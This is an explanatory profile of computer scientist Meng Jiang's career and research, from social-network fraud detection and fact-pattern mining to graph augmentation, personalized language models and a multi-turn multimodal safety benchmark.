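# Meng Jiang: from data mining at Tsinghua to language model research at Notre Dame

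## Who is Meng Jiang, and what posts has he held?

Meng Jiang is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, where he holds a named chair. He also founded and runs the Data Mining towards Decision Making (DM2) Lab, which works mainly on text and graph data. He took both his degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing and spent two years at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign before he joined Notre Dame in 2017. Since 2024 he and his students have also published on machine unlearning, which covers techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model.

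Jiang has worked in several fields, including data mining, which means using algorithms to find useful patterns in large collections of data. A typical collection is a social network's record of who follows whom. A program might search it for accounts that behave too much alike to belong to independent people. Computer scientists call such a record a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them.

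Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of programs that read, analyze or write human language. Its central tool today is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images or other kinds of data.

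Those parameters make machine unlearning hard. What a model learns from one document mixes into the same numbers as everything else it has learned, so deleting the document from the training data afterwards doesn't change the model. A developer could train a new model without the document, but this is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge. Researchers call the examples the model should lose the forget set, and the examples on which it should perform as well as before the retain set. Utility is how well the model still does its ordinary tasks after unlearning. Damaging a model can also make it forget, so a result on the forget set means little without a measure of utility.

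### Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois

Several researchers publish under the name Meng Jiang. Notre Dame's Jiang is listed as *Meng Jiang 0001* in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Entries 0002 to 0004 are for people at the Rochester Institute of Technology, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and Shandong Agricultural University. The USTC Lab for Data Science lists another *Meng Jiang*, a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, who is easier to confuse with him because both have worked on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or posts to users. Notre Dame's Jiang was publishing on these systems by 2014, but the student only began his bachelor's degree in 2017, so a paper's date will often show which of them wrote it.

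Meng Jiang earned a bachelor of engineering in computer science and technology at Tsinghua in 2010 and a doctorate in the same subject there in 2015, according to his department's profile, the University of Notre Dame's *Meng Jiang*. He also spent time at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in 2012–2013 according to dblp, presumably on a research visit during his doctorate. Of his seven papers from 2014 and 2015 in the bibliography, he wrote four with Christos Faloutsos, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on mining large graphs. All four deal with suspicious behavior in large networks or similar data.

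Neither the bibliography nor the department's profile names Jiang's doctoral adviser. Peng Cui and Shiqiang Yang of Tsinghua are co-authors on all seven of those papers, and Yang's name comes last on six. Computer scientists often put the senior researcher last, so Yang is the most likely adviser, perhaps with Cui in a supporting role.

From 2015 to 2017 Jiang was a postdoctoral researcher at Illinois. His papers tie him closely to the group of Jiawei Han, one of the best-known researchers in data mining. Han's university homepage, *Jiawei Han*, lists the textbook *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques*, which first came out in 2000 and reached its fourth edition in 2023. For 2017, dblp lists five papers by Jiang and Han, all with Han as last author. Some of the other co-authors also wrote books with Han: Xiang Ren on mining facts from text, and Jialu Liu and Jingbo Shang on mining phrases.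 Jiang had mostly studied what people do on social networks while at Tsinghua, and at Illinois he turned toward text. He also kept publishing with his old colleagues Cui and Yang, who co-authored two more of his papers from 2017.

### Rank and publications at Notre Dame

Jiang joined Notre Dame in 2017 and has been there since. In 2022 he won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much basic research. The NSF reserves this award for assistant professors who do not yet have tenure. By 2025 Notre Dame was calling him an associate professor, the rank between assistant and full professor. He was therefore promoted between 2022 and 2025, but the exact year is unclear.

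Jiang had not become a full professor by November 2026, when his department still listed him as an associate professor. The University of Notre Dame's *Faculty Promotions*, the provost's list on the university's website that month, lists three members of his department as promoted to full professor (Collin McMillan, Timothy Weninger and Xiangliang Zhang), but not Jiang.

His publication venues have changed much more than his rank. In 2014, all four of his conference papers appeared at data mining or web conferences. For 2024, dblp lists sixteen conference papers, ten of them at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL, three of the main NLP conferences. None of the sixteen appeared at KDD, the data mining conference where he published two of the four 2014 papers. By spring 2025, dblp listed 35 journal items and 115 conference items under his name, including editorials, tutorials and workshop papers.

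Jiang was one of six presenters of a tutorial at ACL in May 2022. *Knowledge-Augmented Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists him and his student Wenhao Yu from Notre Dame, two presenters from Microsoft, and two from the University of Southern California. The tutorial covered ways to give language programs outside knowledge, for instance from a dictionary or a database of facts, so that they don't have to rely only on what they learned in training. In 2024 Springer published a 95-page book under the same title with Jiang as first author.

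### The chair and the labs

Since July 1, 2025, Jiang has been the Frank M. Freimann Collegiate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering. According to the Notre Dame College of Engineering's *Seven engineering faculty named collegiate professors*, the university and the college award collegiate professorships for excellence in research, teaching and service, and faculty at any of the three ranks can receive one. Jiang can therefore hold the title and remain an associate professor.

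The Freimann titles are also easy to confuse. Thomas O'Sullivan in electrical engineering and David Richter in civil engineering received Freimann collegiate chairs on the same day. Nitesh Chawla, in Jiang's own department, is the Frank M. Freimann Professor of Computer Science and Engineering, without the word "Collegiate".

Chawla is also the founding director of the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society, a Notre Dame institute that brings researchers in data and AI together with people in other fields. The Lucy Family Institute (2024) listed Jiang and Tengfei Luo, a professor of aerospace and mechanical engineering, as joint advisers to Sobin Alosious, one of its postdoctoral researchers. Luo and Jiang have published together since 2022, in part on polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. Jiang is also a Lucy Family Institute Fellow, though the evidence for this is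 thinner than for his other posts because it comes from a copy of his own homepage, last updated on April 10, 2026.

His largest role at the institute is co-director of the Foundation Models and Applications Lab, which opened in 2025. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks; LLMs are the most familiar kind. Jiang directs the lab with Xiangliang Zhang, who also heads her own lab on machine intelligence and knowledge engineering. In the Lucy Family Institute's announcement, *Notre Dame’s Foundation Models and Applications Lab catalyzes interdisciplinary AI advancements*, Jiang described the difficulty as one of reliability, because a model has to stay accurate, useful and safe across very different tasks.

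Jiang founded the DM2 Lab, which has its own students and projects. It is now part of the University of Notre Dame's Foundation Models and Applications Lab (FMAL), a joint venture of faculty from several fields. FMAL's research areas include chemistry, polymers, geoscience, the flow of liquids and gases, mental health, chart reading, and the prevention of laboratory accidents.

He also has smaller affiliations. Notre Dame's cancer research institute has a profile of him, *Meng Jiang*, for his work on mining the biomedical literature, which aims to turn published papers into organized networks of facts that a program can search and reason over. By his own account, he and a colleague have been organizing a university working group on "physical AI" since January 2026.

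### The Tech Ethics Lab program chair

In August 2025 Notre Dame announced that Jiang would be one of three program chairs of the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab. The lab is part of the university's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good and studies ethical questions about AI and other technologies. IBM has committed $20 million to it. Walton reported in *Meng Jiang, Paul Scherz, and Tim Weninger named ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab* that each chair receives $100,000 a year for a three-year term, which the university can renew.

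The money is for building up a research program in technology and ethics that fits the lab's mission. Walton describes Jiang's research as "computational behavior modeling", which means using records of what people do to predict or explain what they will do next. The applications she gives are intelligent assistance, recommender systems and question answering. She lists seven topics of his recent projects, including machine unlearning in LLMs, personalized LLMs and several methods for learning from graphs. The chair may well pay for some unlearning research, but Walton doesn't tie Jiang's share of the money to that or any other project.

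Walton also writes that many of Jiang's projects involve experts from other fields and try to "address ethical challenges by design". The phrase fits unlearning reasonably well, since a model that has lost private or dangerous information needs no filter to withhold it. However, the description comes from the university that appointed him and is little evidence of how well any of the methods work.

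The other two chairs are Paul Scherz, a theologian who writes on virtue ethics, medicine and AI, and Tim Weninger, who studies how people create and consume information online. Weninger is a colleague in Jiang's department and an occasional co-author.

### Honors

Apart from the two chairs, the honor Notre Dame mentions most is his NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. The Tech Ethics Lab's biography of him, the University of Notre Dame's *Meng Jiang*, includes the award, and the Lucy Family Institute connects it to his work on AI systems that assist people with mental health conditions.

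While he was a postdoc, Microsoft (2016) included him in a list of twenty "rising stars" of KDD, published through its academic search service. The list gives his affiliation as Tsinghua, although he had by then moved to Illinois. This is almost certainly the same Meng Jiang, because he had published two papers at KDD in 2014 and another in 2016, and dblp lists no Tsinghua affiliation for anyone else of that name.

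The University of Notre Dame credits Jiang with "award-winning articles" but does not name them. Other biographical notes list three honors: best paper finalist at KDD in 2014, a best paper award at a 2020 KDD workshop on deep learning for graphs, and a distinguished paper award in 2021 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Jiang had only one paper at ICSE that year, *Traceability Transformed*, so the award must be for that paper. Its first author was Jinfeng Lin, and it used a pretrained language model to recover the links between a software project's documents and its code.

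## What did he work on at Tsinghua and Illinois?

At Tsinghua, Jiang worked on recommending things to social network users and on catching accounts that cheat. His main method from those years, CatchSync, finds accounts that are paid to follow others. His main method from Illinois, MetaPAD, finds the recurring phrases that people use to state facts.

Jiang worked on recommendation first. In *Social contextual recommendation*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2012) considered two reasons why somebody might take up an item online, personal taste and the influence of other people. They used matrix factorization, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers until combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the recorded choices, and the same calculation then predicts choices the user hasn't made yet. Jiang and colleagues added social influence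 to this calculation and reported better results than earlier methods on data from two Chinese social networks.

### CatchSync and paid followers

Twitter users who want to look popular can buy followers, often in batches of 1,000 or more. The seller creates fake accounts, or takes over real ones with malware, and makes them follow the customer. Filters that check posts and profiles often miss these accounts because they don't have to post anything. In *CatchSync*, a 2014 KDD paper, Jiang, Cui and colleagues looked only at who follows whom. In a copy of the Twitter network from 2009, they found about three million accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group.

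CatchSync describes every followed account by its number of followers and its "authoritativeness", a score that depends on how much weight those followers carry in the network. Fake followers carry little weight, so someone who buys followers has less authority than a celebrity with equally many. The program then sorts the accounts into the cells of a grid with lines at powers of two. For example, accounts with 1,024 to 2,047 followers and similar authority share a cell. For two accounts v and w, c(v, w) is 1 if they share a cell and 0 if they don't.

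Now take an account u that follows d others in a network of N accounts. Its synchronicity measures how alike the accounts it follows are to one another:

sync(u) = [sum of c(v, w) over all pairs of accounts that u follows] / (d × d)

Its normality measures how alike they are to accounts in general:

norm(u) = [sum of c(v, w) over every v that u follows and every w in the network] / (d × N)

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose u follows ten accounts. That makes 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, because the formula counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each account with itself. If all ten share one cell, all 100 pairs are alike and synchronicity is 1. If the ten spread evenly over five cells, each cell holds two accounts and gives 2 × 2 = 4 alike pairs. That makes 20 alike pairs in total, so synchronicity is 20/100 = 0.2.

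High synchronicity isn't suspicious by itself. Most people on a social network have few followers, so if someone follows ten friends, all ten may well be in the same crowded cell. If the network has a million accounts and that cell holds 300,000 of them, normality is 0.3. If the ten accounts are instead in a cell of only 1,000, normality is 0.001, and the user is following ten accounts of the same rare kind.

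To combine the two measures, Jiang and colleagues proved that an account with normality n can't have a synchronicity below

s_min(n) = (−Gn² + 2n − s_b) / (1 − G × s_b)

Here G is the number of cells and s_b is the synchronicity of the whole network. An account that followed a perfect cross-section of the network would be exactly on this curve. An account's suspicion score is its height above the curve, sync(u) − s_min(norm(u)). *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks*, the longer journal version from 2016, gives this formula in full. The program flags every account whose score is more than three standard deviations above the average. With 3,200 cells and an s_b of 0.1, the user with ten ordinary friends scores about 0.1, while the user who follows ten accounts of a rare kind scores almost 1. To find the customers, the program then looks for accounts with an unusually large share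 of flagged followers.

### How well CatchSync worked

The first tests used artificial networks of one to three million accounts, in which the researchers planted 31,000 fake followers. They reported an accuracy between 0.956 and 0.998, compared with 0.755 to 0.827 for the best of three earlier methods. Fake accounts can hide by also following people who aren't customers. When half of each fake account's follows went to random users, accuracy fell to 0.764, and when half went to popular users, it fell to 0.792. The best earlier method scored 0.525 and 0.433 in the same tests.

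The real data were much larger. The Twitter network had 41.7 million accounts and 1.5 billion links, and the network from Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, had 117 million accounts and 3.1 billion links. Five student volunteers judged 1,000 accounts from each network, half of which CatchSync had flagged. An account counted as suspicious if at least three volunteers judged it suspicious.

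CatchSync reached an accuracy of 0.751 on Twitter and 0.694 on Weibo. SPOT, an earlier method that reads the text of posts, reached 0.597 and 0.653. Combining the two, by flagging every account that either method flagged, worked best, at 0.813 and 0.785, because SPOT catches spammers who post many links but follow few people. The gains of 36% and 20% that the paper's abstract reports for CatchSync are actually those of the combination over SPOT. CatchSync alone was 26% more accurate than SPOT on Twitter and 6% more accurate on Weibo.

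These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. CatchSync had flagged 500 of the 1,000 Twitter accounts, but the volunteers found only 173 of the 1,000 suspicious, so by the volunteers' labels at least 327 of the flagged accounts were innocent. A program that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 0.827, higher than either CatchSync or the combination. Such a program would also have had high accuracy on the artificial networks, because the planted accounts made up only about 3% of the smallest one and less of the others. CatchSync did rank suspicious accounts better than its rivals, so the comparison between methods is still some evidence in its favor.

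Jiang and colleagues attributed the false alarms to accounts that have ordinary names and profiles but follow the same people in step, a pattern that is hard to see one profile at a time. That's plausible but can't be confirmed from the volunteers' labels, and the network itself provides better support. Normally, a chart of how many people each account follows is a smooth curve, but the Twitter chart had a spike at 20. The spike disappeared once the researchers removed the flagged accounts, even though CatchSync doesn't use that chart to find them. The largest group it flagged consisted of 91,035 followers and the 667 accounts they followed, including a real estate agent with 164,700 followers.

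### Scoring dense blocks

CatchSync uses only links, but fraud leaves other traces, such as shared internet (IP) addresses or bursts of posts within a few minutes. In *A General Suspiciousness Metric for Dense Blocks in Multimodal Data*, Jiang, Beutel and colleagues (2015) asked how to compare groups that stand out in different ways. For example, one group of 200 users might send 5,000 tweets from 5 IP addresses, while another group of 500 users sends 10,000 tweets about one topic from 500 addresses within ten minutes.

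Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the group would occur if the same activity fell at random across all users, addresses, topics and times, so a less likely group scores higher. Jiang, Beutel and colleagues used the score in a search program called CrossSpot in *Spotting Suspicious Behaviors in Multimodal Data* (2016). *No Place to Hide* (2018), a later paper on fraud detection, describes CrossSpot as starting from a random group and adjusting one dimension at a time until no such change raises the score. This can miss a higher-scoring group, so Jiang and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting points. On Weibo it found 225 users who had retweeted one message 27,313 times from two IP addresses.

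### From behavior to text

Jiang had published with Han well before he joined him at Illinois. The dblp bibliography lists a 2010 paper they wrote with others on how influence in networks depends on the topic, and a 2012 paper on diversity in social media. In 2016 Jiang, Faloutsos and Han wrote *CatchTartan*, which was still about behavior. By 2017 most of Jiang's papers with Han were about turning text into organized facts.

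Jiang's subject changed more than his approach. At both Tsinghua and Illinois, he looked for combinations that appear more often than chance would explain. If thousands of accounts follow the same 20 people, a script probably controls them. Similarly, if a country, the word "president" and a politician's name appear in the same order in thousands of sentences, the phrase probably names the country's president.

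### How MetaPAD finds facts

In *MetaPAD*, Jiang, Shang and colleagues (2017) called such a phrase a meta pattern. It mixes ordinary words with types, as in "COUNTRY president POLITICIAN". The best earlier system of this kind, PATTY, analyzed the grammar of each sentence and kept the shortest grammatical path between two names. This was slow for long sentences and often dropped useful words beside a name, such as "president" before "Barack Obama".

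MetaPAD finds text patterns without analyzing grammar. Existing tools first join phrases such as "prime minister" into single units and replace names with types such as COUNTRY. There are 113 types for names and six for data such as numbers and months. MetaPAD then collects every sequence of up to 20 units that occurs often enough, producing a huge, messy list that includes fragments like "of COUNTRY".

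A classifier scores each candidate from 0 to 1. It learns from about 100 patterns that people have labeled as good or bad, and it looks at five things:

- how often the pattern occurs
- whether its parts occur together more often than chance predicts
- whether it contains informative words
- whether it is complete, rather than a piece of a longer pattern
- whether it fits many different names

For the second of these, suppose a text has a million units, "COUNTRY president" occurs 1,000 times and POLITICIAN occurs 10,000 times. If the two were independent, POLITICIAN would follow "COUNTRY president" about 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 times. If it followed 800 times instead, that would be strong evidence that the parts belong together.

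Raw counts can mislead, because the same words may count toward several overlapping patterns. Many sentences name the president of one country and then the prime minister of another, so "POLITICIAN and prime minister POLITICIAN" looks like a common pattern. MetaPAD therefore cuts each sentence into pieces that don't overlap, choosing the cuts that give the highest total score. Then it counts again, retrains the classifier and repeats the cutting. In the paper's example, the misleading pattern fell from 532 occurrences to 94, and its score fell from 0.70 to 0.23. "COUNTRY president POLITICIAN" kept 2,785 of its 2,912 occurrences, and its score rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

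The next step groups patterns that mean the same thing. Two patterns can match only if they contain the same types. A second trained model uses the words they share, the similarity of their other words, and the facts they both extract to predict whether they are synonyms. MetaPAD links the matching patterns in a graph and groups those that all link to one another. This helps most with rare phrases. A sentence about "President Blaise Compaoré's government of Burkina Faso" uses an unusual pattern, but the grouping lets MetaPAD put the fact with those extracted by more common patterns.

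Finally, MetaPAD sets how specific the types should be. If more than 80% of the names under a broad type also have a narrower type, it switches to the narrower level. It then drops any narrow type that has at most a tenth as many names as the most common narrow type under the same broad type. In patterns about presidents, LOCATION becomes COUNTRY and PERSON becomes POLITICIAN. In patterns about age, PERSON stays, because all kinds of people have ages.

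### MetaPAD's results

The main test used 62,146 news articles and 13.2 million tweets, all from 2015. The researchers looked for eight kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a county's sheriff, and checked 5,621 extracted facts by hand. They found 2,400 true ones in the news and 2,090 in the tweets. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a method's extractions that are true) with recall (the share of the true facts it finds), and 1 is a perfect score. MetaPAD appears twice because it can start from broad types and narrow them, or start from narrow types and merge them.

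| Method | F1, news | True facts, news | F1, tweets | True facts, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie | 0.035 | 288 | 0.009 | 115 |
| ReNoun | 0.131 | 562 | 0.082 | 698 |
| PATTY | 0.309 | 860 | 0.203 | 860 |
| MetaPAD, from broad types | 0.416 | 1,355 | 0.415 | 1,111 |
| MetaPAD, from narrow types | 0.424 | 1,040 | 0.383 | 975 |

MetaPAD clearly beat PATTY, and most of its lead on tweets came from better patterns rather than grouping. Without grouping, the broad-type version still scored 0.362 on tweets. MetaPAD also processed the news articles in 29 minutes, while PATTY took 10.1 hours.

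The test favored MetaPAD somewhat. Ollie mostly extracts relations that verbs express, while all eight kinds of fact in the test were nouns like "president" or "winner". The list of true facts also came from what the competing methods had extracted, so a fact that all of them missed didn't count against any of them, and real recall must be lower than the scores. The researchers also ran MetaPAD on 463,040 medical abstracts, where it found patterns showing which bacteria resist which antibiotics, but they gave examples without scores.

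### What replaced these methods

CatchSync and MetaPAD are now mainly of historical interest. Fraud researchers soon paid more attention to camouflage, in which fraudsters add honest-looking links or hijack real accounts. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, introduced a detector for such cases called FRAUDAR. Beutel and Faloutsos, who had worked on CatchSync, were coauthors. Much of the field has since moved to graph neural networks, which learn from data which features of an account and its neighbors matter, so researchers don't have to design measures like synchronicity by hand. By 2020, Jiang was publishing on the use of these networks to detect unusual behavior.

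Neural networks that label each word of a sentence as part of a fact replaced pattern lists for extracting facts from text, and Jiang co-wrote a paper of this kind in 2019. Today a user can ask an LLM to list the facts in a passage without preparing patterns or types. Pattern matching still takes less computation on very large collections, and a person can read the patterns to see why the program extracted a given fact.

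## What does his Notre Dame lab study, and what was the CAREER award for?

At Notre Dame, Jiang began working with the kinds of neural networks that had replaced methods like CatchSync and MetaPAD. The DM2 Lab uses them on graphs and text for problems such as designing molecules and tailoring a language model to its user. His CAREER award funded a project on giving better answers to people who look for mental health support on social media.

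### Adding and removing links

A graph neural network predicts a property of each node, such as the field of a paper in a citation network. Each layer roughly averages a node's features with those of its neighbors and then applies trained weights, so misleading links make the predictions worse. Suppose a feature is 1 for biology papers and 0 for physics papers, and a biology paper links to one biology paper and two physics papers. Its average, counting itself, is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, which doesn't indicate either field. Replacing one physics link with a link to another biology paper raises the average to 0.75.

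In *Data Augmentation for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to make such changes automatically. Data augmentation means training a model on altered versions of the data so that it handles new cases better. This is easy with photographs, which a program can flip or rotate, but graphs have no obvious equivalent. Adding nodes would mean inventing their features and labels, and deleting nodes would lose data, so the researchers changed only the links.

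Zhao and colleagues proved that classifying nodes becomes trivial if every node links to all the nodes in its class and to no others, because the network then gives every node in a class the same representation. Nobody can build that graph without knowing the classes, so they trained another network to estimate the probability of each possible link, using only the existing links and the nodes' features. Nodes of the same class tend to link to one another, so links with high estimated probabilities connect nodes of the same class much more often than random links do.

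Their method has two versions. GAug-M changes the graph once, by adding the likeliest missing links and removing the least likely existing ones, and uses the new graph for both training and prediction. GAug-O draws a slightly different graph at each training step but makes its predictions on the original graph, which suits networks that change too quickly to clean up every time. In GAug-O, the probability that a link appears in a drawn graph is

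P = αM + (1 − α)A

Here M is the estimated probability of the link, A is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight given to the estimate. With α at 0.3, an existing link with an M of 0.2 stays with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76. A missing link with an M of 0.9 appears with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The researchers tested both versions with four types of graph neural network on six datasets: two citation networks, two social networks, a set of protein interactions and a map of US air traffic. Averaged over the datasets, GAug-M improved scores by 4.6% to 10.9%, depending on the type of neural network, and GAug-O by 2.1% to 6.3%. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers with only 140 labeled for training, a standard graph neural network's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.5% with GAug-M and 83.6% with GAug-O. The largest gain was on the social network Flickr,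 where the score of one type of neural network rose from 46.9% to 63.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the gains on social networks were so large because spam and bots fill them with misleading links, the kind of activity Jiang had tried to detect with CatchSync.

GAug-O was less reliable, and on Flickr it lowered accuracy by about one point for two of the four types. The gains from both versions shrink as more labels become available. GAug-M is also hard to use on large networks because it stores a probability for every pair of nodes. For the Twitter network in the CatchSync paper, it would have to store about 1.7 quadrillion numbers.

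Jiang is the fifth of six authors. The first author, Tong Zhao of Notre Dame, did the work as an intern at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap employed the other four.

### Designing molecules

A molecule is also a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Chemists often know which properties they want and need to find a molecule that has them, a problem called inverse design. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model for this in *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation*. During training, a program scrambles the atoms and bonds of known molecules step by step, and a neural network learns to reverse the scrambling. To design a new molecule, the network starts from a random graph and unscrambles it.

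Their system, Graph DiT, scrambles and restores atoms and bonds together rather than separately. It also takes several target properties as direct input, so it doesn't need a separate predictor to guide each step. Liu, Xu and colleagues used it on small molecules and polymers. Jiang is the last of four authors, after Tengfei Luo, his regular collaborator on polymers.

Luo also co-wrote a newer Notre Dame paper, *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method further trains a graph diffusion model on the model's own chemically valid outputs, giving more weight to those closer to the target. This cut the error in the target properties by up to 53.0% compared with the strongest earlier methods, and more than 99% of the molecules were chemically valid.

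### A model that writes its own background reading

In 2022, the standard way to answer factual questions by computer was to retrieve passages from Wikipedia and have a language model read them. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, replaced the search with a language model. Their method, GenRead, asks the model to write a background passage about the question, then gives it the passage and the question together and asks for an answer. In probability terms, the chance of answer a to question q is a sum over possible passages d:

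p(a | q) = sum of p(a | d, q) × p(d | q)

Nobody can sum over every possible passage, so GenRead uses a single likely one.

The model was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to read ten passages at once. Repeating the same request to InstructGPT to get ten passages mostly produced repetition, so they varied the examples in the request. They collected one passage for each training question, grouped the question-passage pairs by similarity, and included five pairs from a different group in each request.

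The main test sets were Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no passage | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| InstructGPT with Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| InstructGPT with its own passage | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Trained reader, ten Wikipedia passages | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
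| Trained reader, ten Google passages | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Trained reader, ten generated passages | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |

Writing a passage helped InstructGPT even though it added no outside information. A model can evidently hold facts that a direct question doesn't bring out, which also matters when testing whether a model has forgotten something. The average gain over the three sets is 4.9 points by this table, but Yu and colleagues give it as 6.9 in their text. They corrected the table in a second version, so the 6.9 is probably left over from the first.

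They also tested GenRead on fact checking and conversation. GenRead raised InstructGPT's accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER from 77.6% to 80.4%, but Google search raised it to 82.9%.

Generated passages can be easier to use than retrieved ones because they address the question directly. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, the Wikipedia search returned a sentence about the Olympic Games that mentioned Olympia, while InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. But a model can generate false statements, and it has no information about events after its training. Yu and colleagues blamed outdated knowledge for the weak result on Natural Questions, where many answers depend on the date. Using retrieved and generated passages together worked better than using either alone.

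GenRead is now of historical interest, since InstructGPT is long obsolete and current chatbots can search the web for fresh facts. Jiang is the last of its nine authors, and his student Wenhao Yu, the first author, did the work during an internship at Microsoft.

### The CAREER project

Many people with anxiety, depression or other mental illnesses turned to social media for support during and after the pandemic. Cruise explains in *Meng Jiang receives NSF CAREER award for new computational framework* that the people who reply often don't know enough to help. Jiang's CAREER project, "Synergistic Approaches for Specialized Intelligent Assistance", set out to develop algorithms for better informed and more complete answers.

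It combines three methods:

- behavior representation, which turns records of what people do into a form that a program can compare
- information extraction, which turns text into organized facts
- text generation, which writes the reply

Cruise doesn't explain how the three work together. Presumably the first would work out what a person needs, the second would gather reliable facts, and the third would write the answer from them. The list closely follows Jiang's career, because he studied behavior at Tsinghua, extraction at Illinois and text generation at Notre Dame. Cruise mentions technical support and online education as other possible uses.

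The university announced the award in July 2022. NDWorks' *Six Notre Dame faculty receive prestigious NSF early career awards* lists each of that year's grants at $500,000 or more over five years but gives no separate figure for Jiang.

It's harder to tell what the project has produced. These sources show no sign of a finished mental health assistant. The closest match among the papers that dblp lists from 2023 to early 2025 is *Embedding Mental Health Discourse for Community Recommendation* (2023), with Jiang as last of four authors. Judging by its title, it is about directing people to suitable online communities, which is only part of the plan. The money may also have supported more general work on language models. The GenRead paper and a 2025 paper on training language models both acknowledge the same three NSF grants, one of which could be the CAREER award, but neither paper identifies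 it.

### One small module per user

An assistant should also suit the person using it, but training a separate large model for everyone would cost far too much. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each user a small module, which is trained on that person's history and plugs into a fixed large model shared by everyone.

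By default, the module uses LoRA, a technique that adds a compact correction to a large grid of parameters. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. A typical correction uses two grids of 4,096 by 8, or 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many. This design also makes forgetting easier in principle, because deleting a user's module removes whatever the system learned by training on that user's data. Jiang is the last of the paper's six authors.

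Even small modules add up when there are millions of users, and *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) identifies computation and storage as the main resource demands. In another 2024 paper, Jiang and two co-authors proposed sharing pieces of modules between users. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes using a separate network to generate each user's module directly from their profile instead of training it.

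### Balancing several goals in training

Developers often want a model's answers to be correct, short and clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To train for several goals, developers usually give each goal's score a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores.

Fixed weights can miss good compromises. Suppose one model scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both goals, so someone might reasonably prefer the third. But with any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two gets a total of at least 0.5, while the third gets only 0.4. The Pareto front is the set of results that can't improve on one goal without losing on another.

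Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways around this in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. One keeps the user's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is higher when the model has just reached a combination of scores that extends the Pareto front. The other changes the weights during training, raising a goal's weight if learning it still changes the model a lot and also helps with the other goals.

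Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on math problems. With one common training algorithm, changing the reward weights during training produced answers that were 83.6% accurate and averaged 650 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best fixed weights gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens. The weight for brevity soon fell from a third to about a fifth, because the model quickly learned to be brief, while accuracy took longer to improve. With another algorithm, changing the weights made answers shorter and clearer but one percentage point less accurate than the best fixed weights did. Multiplying the total reward gave less consistent results.

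The methods can't remove a real conflict between goals. On two other small models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and Yining Lu and colleagues found only limited gains. Jiang is the last of nine authors. The other eight did the work at Amazon, where Lu, the first author, was an intern from Notre Dame.

### Safety over a whole conversation

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models can detect when a question that is harmless by itself becomes dangerous in context, using conversations with three user turns. In one example, the image shows people near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what a person in a red jacket is doing, then how close different people are to the edge, and finally which part of the rock might give way. In a harmless version, the last question is about safety equipment. Other conversations start with an openly harmful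 aim and continue with innocent-looking questions, so the model has to take that aim into account when it answers them.

The benchmark has 12,032 conversations and 18,048 questions about the user's intent. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. When the danger built up gradually, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, scoring 4.32 to GPT 5.2's 3.40, but GPT 5.2 was more helpful, scoring 3.82 to 3.45. When the harmful aim came first, GPT 5.2 scored 4.50 for safety, tied for the highest, and 4.15 for helpfulness, the highest. A model can therefore be both safe and helpful, at least when the danger is obvious from the start.

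GPT-5-mini was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might favor OpenAI's models, though Liu and colleagues found that the ratings were consistent with human judgments. The images show everyday scenes, so the results may not apply to fields like medicine or law. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

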